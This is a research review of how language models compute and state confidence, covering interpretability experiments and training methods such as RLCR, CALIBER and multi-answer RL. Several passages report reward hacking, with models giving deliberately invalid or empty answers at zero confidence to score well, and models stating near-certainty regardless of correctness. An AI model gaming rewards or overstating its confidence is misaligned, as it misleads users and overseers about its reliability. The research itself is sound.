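Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities by changing the internal state of Gemma 3 27B while it rated its answers. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. The model has 62 layers, and at each token every layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. The activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

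The researchers showed the model a trivia question and the answer it had given before. The prompt then had a line break, instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The line break matters because nothing before it mentions a rating. If the model evaluated its answer only when asked, it would have to do so after the instructions, and changing confidence information at the line break should have no effect. If the model instead evaluates an answer right after reading it, the result could already be stored at the line break.

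In the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so correctness could not explain the difference between the groups. They subtracted the average activations of the low-rated group from those of the high-rated group to get a direction associated with high ratings. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 for the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon, where the model produces the rating.

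Steering the token after the line break had no effect. Neither did steering the last token before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. This is evidence that the model doesn't simply report the signals that led it to choose its answer.

The researchers used patching to test whether the activations at the line break are enough to restore a rating. They took 200 highly rated answers and replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon at a late layer recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from those activations.

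The researchers used noising to test whether the same activations are necessary. They replaced the activations with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers, which removed whatever was specific to the answer at hand. This partly disrupted the ratings both at the line break, mostly around layer 25, and at the final colon, after layer 30.

Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions to test whether they carried an evaluation of the answer or just its content. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-rated one, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between similarly rated answers, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations might cause. The shifts peaked at layer 26.

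A further experiment traced the information's route by preventing some tokens from reading others. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break from reading the answer had a similar effect, but at earlier layers. In the long prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break directly made no difference, probably because the information could also travel through the many instruction tokens in between.

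The ratings also contain information that token probabilities do not. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum, explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. That figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering worked best, so some of this information may not affect the rating. Despite this extra information, the rating was slightly worse than the average token log-probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

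Kumaran and colleagues think this route is the main one in the settings they studied, but not the only one. Their experiments recovered a quarter of the lost confidence, so other routes may contribute. Most of the experiments used short factual answers and did not allow the model to reason before rating, and none tested whether instructing it to sound cautious changes the stored evaluation or only the final wording. The main patching and swapping results also held for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

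These results also held for Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, with one exception. Adding noise to the line break had no effect, probably because the reasoning trace carried the same information. Magistral gave about 92% of its answers the top rating, "Almost certain". A model can therefore store an evaluation of its answer and still state nearly the same confidence every time.

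### Why smaller models overstate their confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones in each version, and selected the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced that preference.

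In these cases, most of the preference was traced to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Many of the same components appeared in all three datasets, which suggests their role does not depend on one kind of question.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the activity of ten components across the full datasets. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing the components' activations with an average lowered Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler change gave Llama a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161, so the stronger change probably reduced discrimination somewhat. Platt scaling, a standard method of adjusting the stated numbers afterward, gave a slightly better ECE than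 the stronger change, at 0.008. The intervention is more useful as evidence of where the overconfidence arises than as a way to correct it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", although he was a politician. Across such cases, replacing the model's answer with the correct one reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.50 on their scale. A plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", reduced it by 7.71, and an irrelevant one, such as "board game", by 8.68. They conclude that the components make the model express confidence in whatever it has said, whether or not it is true.

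A less damning explanation of the same result is that the model has wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect. It should then be less confident in any other answer, including the right one, and its confidence in "architect" would accurately reflect its mistaken belief. The test shows that these components do not detect the truth, but either a mistaken belief or a default habit of sounding sure could produce that result.

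Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the models they studied contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but do not state it. They worked with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly versions not yet trained as assistants. For each question, they measured how often the model answered correctly in 50 attempts. They then trained two probes, each a weighted sum of the model's activations, one to predict that frequency and one to predict the confidence the model stated.

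Both probes worked on new questions. One explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the other explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But they used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. On this account, the model's stated confidence is wrong because it depends on a different direction from the one that carries information about accuracy.

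The evidence for completely separate directions is somewhat weaker, because the two probes used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence. When Miao and Ungar used the confidence prompt alone to compare the direction separating high from low confidence with the one separating high from low accuracy, the similarity reached 0.26. When a prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell to −0.63, so the directions were largely opposed.

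Miao and Ungar call this drop "reasoning contamination" because they believe that working on the problem distorts the confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to solve anything. Reasoning therefore cannot have caused the drop. It may instead show that asking for two things at once changes how the model arrives at a confidence.

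They also used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the stated number on each question. This reduced Mistral's ECE on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033. The steered number is an average over 50 samples per question, so a user who asked once might not see the same improvement.

The small models in Cacioli's and Ferdous's experiments hardly varied their stated confidence. With a short prompt asking for an answer and a percentage, Gemma 3 4B stated a confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were correct. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how spread out its first-token probabilities were and up to 0.837 for probes of its activations. In Ferdous's experiments, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 conditions, from clean photographs to nearly black ones.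 Ferdous used one prompt per model and warns that the prompt may have helped keep the number constant.

### Whether the findings conflict

Cacioli cites Kumaran and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Miao and Ungar as evidence of a "readout failure", in which a useful internal signal fails to reach the stated number. That describes Miao and Ungar's conclusion well, but it fits Kumaran and colleagues' findings less well, because in their experiments an internal evaluation did reach the number, and changing the evaluation changed the number.

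Much of the apparent conflict comes from studying different things. Miao and Ungar asked models how likely they were to solve a problem, often telling them not to solve it. The models had no answer to evaluate, so these results do not contradict the finding that Gemma evaluates an answer once it has one. Zhao and colleagues examined the end of the prompt, where the model states its confidence, and selected cases in which it was confidently wrong. A model could evaluate its answer just after giving it, then inflate that evaluation before stating its confidence.

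Stated confidence also depends heavily on the prompt and the questions. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.06 for Qwen 2.5 7B when it rated trivia answers on a scale of ten phrases. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.647 for the same model when it rated answers to PopQA with a number from 0 to 99. The questions and the rating scale both differed, so it is unclear from these figures which caused the gap. Comparing Gemma's 27B and 4B versions raises the same problem, because the models differ in size and the researchers also asked them for confidence in different ways.

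Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as sophisticated, while Zhao and colleagues describe confidence that is largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. The steering experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because Kumaran and colleagues built their direction from the model's own ratings. It shows that the model uses the stored evaluation, but not that this evaluation is the best available estimate of the model's accuracy. A better test would shift the activations just after an answer along the direction that predicts accuracy, and check whether the stated confidence changes accordingly. Qwen 2.5 7B would suit this test because all three groups studied a version of it.

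Outside researchers cannot alter the activations of the leading commercial models, so these models have to be considered separately. Their stated confidence carries at least some information. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, a Gemini model's stated confidence on medical exam questions had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with the 0.5 it would have had if the model gave every answer the same number.

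## Training a system to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not encourage this. An answer with a 20% chance of being right receives 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing gives a higher average reward whenever the chance is above zero. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a wrong answer receives 0 whether that confidence was 20% or 100%.

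### Grading that favours guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading of this kind is one reason language models still hallucinate, that is, produce plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

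"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that confident false answers begin in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai et al. expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers compete on benchmarks that discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and adding a separate test for hallucination doesn't change that.

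Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula), so a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. Setting t to 0 gives the usual grading, and AA-Omniscience, which weighs right and wrong answers equally, in effect sets it to 0.5. If the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every t by answering more cautiously at 0.9 than at 0.5. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to settle on one level of caution for all questions.

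The paper argues from incentives and doesn't train a model to test its argument. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained two versions of each of three small and mid-sized models, one with the usual reward and one with a reward that penalised mistakes, then scored both with the penalty. The version trained on the usual reward did worse for all three models on both sets of factual questions.

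### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A threshold only teaches a model whether to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the number it states as well. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the correctness part is worth p on average. The expected Brier score, as before, is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting it from p gives

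expected reward = p² − (p − q)²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.2, stating 0.2 gives an average reward of 0.04, while claiming certainty gives 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score but a reward of 0, so a sincere attempt is still better.

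However, the advantage of a sincere attempt is small on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Either improvement would add 0.10 under the usual reward.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. The logarithmic score charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance then expects

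p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2, this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose. A sincere attempt has a positive expected score only when its chance of success is above about 65%. The Brier score avoids the problem because its unavoidable expected penalty, p(1 − p), is never larger than p, the expected reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, a larger reward for correctness would lead the model to fail deliberately on fewer questions, but no finite reward would remove the problem.

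Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The prompt told the model it could give the invalid answer, which made this strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not adopt this strategy and was only slightly worse than RLCR, with 59.5% accuracy compared with 62.1%.

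Damani and colleagues got a worse result when they dropped the correctness reward and rewarded only the model's Brier score. The model, already trained to answer HotpotQA questions, learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### What RLCR changed

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions and removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on questions with both paragraphs present.

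| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model judging each answer | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained with the correctness reward stated near-certainty almost every time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equaled its share of wrong answers. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. RLCR also did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether the answers were right.

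When the training data was mathematics instead, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed at about 73%. The second model separated right from wrong answers better there, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

Most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than the written analysis. An RLCR model told to skip the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

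RLCR doesn't stop a model from making things up, but the confidence it states can give the reader a useful warning. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the correctness-trained model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but it stated 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that the person was not well known in the field. The model that answered "tuberculosis 0.40" was trained with a version of the RLCR reward extended to several answers.

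### Whether calibration costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy. With Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, RLCR was on average 4.3 points less accurate than the paper's own method, which matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone.

They attribute the loss to a conflict between two training goals. If an overconfident model's confidence is at least somewhat informative, its high-confidence responses are right more often than its other responses. Training for accuracy makes those high-confidence responses more likely, while training to reduce average confidence makes them less likely. Damani and colleagues' result is about which behaviour earns the most reward, so it could hold even if the two goals conflict during training.

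The proof doesn't quite describe RLCR, however. Ma and colleagues analyse an objective that compares the model's average confidence on a question with its average accuracy, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. If an overconfident model always states 0.95, RLCR's calibration term subtracts 0.0025 from the score of a right answer and about 0.90 from the score of a wrong one, so this term also favours right answers.

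Their method, DCPO, avoids any conflict by rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Ma and colleagues report that this reduced the average ECE from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128. In a similar approach, Damani and colleagues had taken a model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy, but its AUROC was only 0.53.

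Two later comparisons found little or no loss of accuracy from RLCR. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 78.6% with RLCR and 78.9% with the correctness reward in a 7-billion-parameter model, and 82.6% and 83.3% respectively in a larger one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, as Ma and colleagues had, and measured mathematics accuracy of 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with the correctness reward. The loss that Ma and colleagues measured is therefore not a general property of RLCR and may depend on details of their training setup.

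### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs argue that a model estimates different things when it states its confidence before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, it can only estimate how often it solves questions like the one it was given, but after answering, it can judge the particular answer it produced.

The CALIBER method trains a model to state both an earlier and a later confidence, each with its own target. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and solves it in six. The target for the earlier confidence is 6/16, or 0.375, in all 16 attempts. The target for the later confidence is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other ten. The reward adds the squared-error scores for both numbers to the usual reward for correctness.

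Training both numbers together from the start did not work. The algorithm compares attempts at the same question and reinforces those with above-average reward. If the early confidence is nearly the same in every attempt, that part of the reward barely differs between attempts and has almost no influence. Finlay and colleagues therefore first trained the early confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 in the 30-billion-parameter one.

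On held-out mathematics problems, the later confidence in the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.092 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.806, against 0.753. In the larger model the two methods were nearly equal, with an ECE of 0.022 for CALIBER and 0.029 for RLCR, and RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. These figures are probably a little optimistic for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. They also left out DCPO's separate rewards for different tokens, so their comparison can't show whether CALIBER is better than the full method.

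Swapping the two targets is a cleaner test of the argument. In the smaller model, the swapped version did slightly better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024. The original assignment had the lower ECE on all three sets of questions from other subjects, at both model sizes. So matching each target to what the model knows at that point seems to matter mainly for unfamiliar questions.

After reasoning, the smaller model's confidence on the other subjects rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small compared with the errors that remain on the hardest questions.

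### Models that rarely state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Wang and colleagues found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Cacioli's small Gemma model is an extreme case, stating maximum or near-maximum confidence for nearly every answer.

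Suppose a model should state a confidence of 0.3 on a question but almost always states 0.95, and states 0.3 only once in a thousand attempts. Stating 0.3 may earn a much higher reward, but the model rarely receives it. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training, the push towards or away from each number is proportional to how often the model already states it. The model therefore changes very slowly, even though 0.95 is far too high.

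Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had shifted among a few high confidence scores, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model's starting point may also explain why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less than an older model in experiments by Damani and colleagues. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's ECE was still 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older model.

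Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on written examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so that low values are no longer rare. They train the model to imitate the confidence in all the examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to reason badly.

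Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods tested. With RLCR, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.14 to 0.09, and accuracy rose by about two points. CalibSFT was less effective by itself. On subjects outside mathematics, it reduced the original model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

### Training a model to abstain

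A user who only wants reliable answers may prefer "I don't know" to a low-confidence answer. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. This training taught the model only to judge whether its chance was above or below that threshold. When a later prompt made it answer every question and state a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, nearly as bad as with the correctness reward.

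Terven and colleagues tested whether a model can adjust to different thresholds. They gave Qwen3-14B factual questions, each with a threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one scored −t, and "I don't know" scored 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t, so under both rules, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. They trained the model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

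With the threshold stated in the prompt but no further training, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Its average score was −0.141, lower than the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining. Four versions of reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious and raised the score to between −0.027 and 0.009. The differences between the versions varied so much from one training run to the next that Terven and colleagues couldn't say which was best.

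They identify one obstacle in the training algorithm, which compares eight responses to the same question. A right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold t. If the model answers all eight times, changing t raises or lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same. The model can learn from the threshold only when it abstains in some of its responses.

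Training a separate selector without changing the model's answers worked better. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of additional weights, trained to predict whether a given answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate of the chance that it was right was above the threshold. Terven and colleagues compared this with a filter that used the original model's P(True) score, adjusted on 500 other questions. With the selector, the system showed answers to 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With the filter, it showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The average score was 0.042 for the selector and 0.024 for the filter.

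The grader accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a reference wording. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. The study covers only one model and three training runs, so it shows that selection can work better than these versions of reinforcement learning, not that it generally does.

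### What carries over to new subjects

All of these methods train models on questions whose answers a program can check, usually mathematics or trivia, but people will use the models for many other tasks. The table compares results on the training subject with averages over other subjects.

| Study and training | ECE, training subject | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, training subject | AUROC, other subjects |
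|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues: RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues: correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues: CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Finlay and colleagues, smaller model: correctness reward | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Finlay and colleagues, smaller model: CALIBER | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

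Training for calibration on one subject also helped on other subjects in all three studies. But ECE was at least twice as high on the other subjects as on the training subject, so we can't assume that answers given there with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC on the other subjects was near 0.7, regardless of its value on the training subject.

The averages hide errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, an easy set, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-trained model. Most of the RLCR model's error must be underconfidence, since a model that is right so often has little room to be overconfident. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so its error there must be mostly overconfidence.

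If the error on each dataset ran mainly in one direction, the model's average confidence was probably around 0.6 on five of the six other datasets, even though its accuracy on them ranged from 42% to 91%. It may have learned to judge HotpotQA questions by whether the paragraphs contained the answer, and to state middling confidence when it had no such clue. Models trained for correctness can look well calibrated on easy questions simply because they state near-certainty and nearly all their answers to those questions are correct.

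SimpleQA was also hard for CALIBER. The smaller model answered 5% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.30, so its average confidence must have been between about 25% and 35%. Its ECE was far better than the correctness-trained model's 0.79, but a user relying on its stated confidence would still expect several times as many right answers as it gave.

Accuracy gains carried over to other datasets even less than calibration gains did. Training on HotpotQA with the correctness reward raised accuracy there by 23 points but by less than one point on the other six datasets. Narrow training can also reduce accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR on mathematics. This gave their best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often reached the right answer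 in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number instead. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Terven and colleagues' selector shows how these errors can affect decisions. They trained and adjusted it on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to questions from NQ-Open, which come from real searches. It still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining. Adjusting its probabilities using graded answers to the new questions might have helped, because a threshold of 0.65 works as intended only if a probability of 0.65 reflects the same chance of being right on both datasets.

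## Listing the less likely answers

A model that is unsure of its answer can also report the alternatives, in one of three common formats. A ranked list orders the candidates but doesn't show how far apart they are. An answer distribution gives each candidate a probability and assigns the remaining probability to unlisted answers. A prediction set is an unordered group of candidates, built so that such sets contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 80%.

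For the patient with a fever and a bloody cough, an answer distribution might be tuberculosis 0.35, pneumonia 0.25, bronchitis 0.25 and something else 0.15. A doctor could turn this into a ranked list by dropping the numbers. If the probabilities are calibrated, she could also get an 80% prediction set by adding candidates from the top until their probabilities total at least 0.80, which here takes all three diseases. She couldn't recover the probabilities from either the list or the set.

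The model's actual output, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, leaves nothing for "something else". As Brom explains, a language model's token probabilities for a list of options add up to at most 1, and the rest lies on other text the model could have written. Jev and Laya, however, divide all the probability among the options the caller wrote. If the caller lists three diseases without an option such as "none of these", and the patient has a fourth disease, the probabilities of the three wrong answers still add up to 1.

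Whether the numbers should add up to 1 depends on the question. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. If only one of these is the cause, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. To find out which it is, the doctor might order a blood count and a urine test. Both tests are appropriate, so each can have a probability close to 1 of being a right choice.

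If exactly one diagnosis can be right, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 add up to 1, which implies that one of the three is certainly right. If several can be right, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71. Puri and colleagues add the probabilities for questions with one right answer and use the second formula for questions with several. Independence is a doubtful assumption for diagnoses, since symptoms that suggest pneumonia often suggest bronchitis too.

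### Why asking again gives the same answer

A user might try to get alternatives by asking the same question several times. This works badly on a model trained with reinforcement learning to repeat its best guess. Puri and colleagues sampled such a model 30 times for each of 5,000 test patients and found an average of about four different diagnoses per patient. Repeated sampling also wastes computation, since each response repeats much of the same reasoning before reaching a diagnosis.

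Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that neither pre-training nor later training rewards a model for spreading its answers in the intended proportions. Even a request for a random city or number tends to produce a narrow range of outputs. They trained 12 models on requests for one random number from a stated mathematical distribution. For kinds of distribution not used in training, the gap between the models' samples and the target typically shrank to between a quarter and a half of its former size.

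The training also helped with requests for random names, foods and landmarks, where the models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens. Some models got worse at arithmetic. A request for a random city has no right answer, so these results don't show that a model would sample each diagnosis as often as patients have that disease.

Correcting a model's mistakes can remove alternatives too. Model editing changes a model's response to a particular question after training, usually by making one answer more likely, which suppresses the others. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) presents SoftEdit, an editor that accepts several answers with a probability for each. It stores a small change to the model's last layer and applies it when a similar question comes up. The target probabilities are the shares of people who gave each answer.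 If 30% of doctors say pneumonia, the edited model should say it about 30% of the time, but the patient's chance of having pneumonia may be quite different.

### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues' method, Multi-Answer RL, trains a model to reason about several candidates and name K different answers in one response. In the simpler version, the reward is the number of right answers. The other version, which produced the tuberculosis example, also asks for a confidence in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

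reward = Σᵢ cᵢ − (1/K) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the answer's stated confidence. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the RLCR reward. A response that repeats an answer gets no reward. The model receives a separate reward for following the required format. On questions with only one right answer, it loses that format reward if its confidences add up to more than 1.

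If answer i has probability pᵢ of being right, it adds on average

pᵢ − (1/K) × [(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

to the reward. As with RLCR, the model does best by stating each answer's true probability, qᵢ = pᵢ. The answer then adds

pᵢ × (1 − 1/K) + pᵢ²/K

which grows with pᵢ, so the best set consists of the K likeliest answers. With K = 3, an answer with probability 0.40 adds 0.32, one with 0.30 adds 0.23, and one with 0.05 adds only 0.03. The result doesn't depend on the answers being independent, because expected values add up either way.

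Training may not reach this optimum. Puri and colleagues also used HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed, and fewer than 30% of the model's sets of three answers contained the one right answer. The model's confidences in its three answers still tended to add up to 1, whereas a calibrated model's would have totaled less than 0.3 on average. The ECE for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

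The reward allowed totals below 1, but the model didn't learn to use them, much as other models rarely try stating low confidence. Not every total can have been 1, though, because the ECE for whole sets would then have been above 0.70, and it was 0.44.

Calibration was much better on DDXPlus, the diagnosis dataset. The ECE was 0.01 for the first answer and 0.02 for whole sets, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 for the version rewarded only for right answers.

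### The cost to the first answer

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus and on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. All the trained models received a reward for correctness only, and every set has three answers.

| Task and method | Right answers per set | Tokens per set | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: single-answer training, three samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 42% if asked for three at once, 50% if sampled |
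| Diagnosis: single-answer training, asked for three at once | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| Diagnosis: multi-answer training | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| Programming: single-answer training, three samples | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| Programming: single-answer training, asked for three at once | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| Programming: multi-answer training | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

The paper is inconsistent about what the "right answers" column measures. The column is labelled as the number of correct answers per set, but the formula divides by three, which gives a share. If 0.79 were a share, the second and third diagnoses would have to be right about 98% of the time, while the first was right only 42% of the time. A number per set is therefore more plausible, although in the paper's appendix the measure falls as K rises, as a share would. The comparison between methods holds either way, because every set has three answers.

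On diagnosis, the model trained to give multiple answers found more correct answers than three separate samples did, with 43% fewer tokens, but its first answer was correct 8 percentage points less often. Most of the token saving came from giving three answers at once, which the single-answer model could also do. When it did, its first answer also became 8 points less accurate, so the loss may come from the format rather than the new training.

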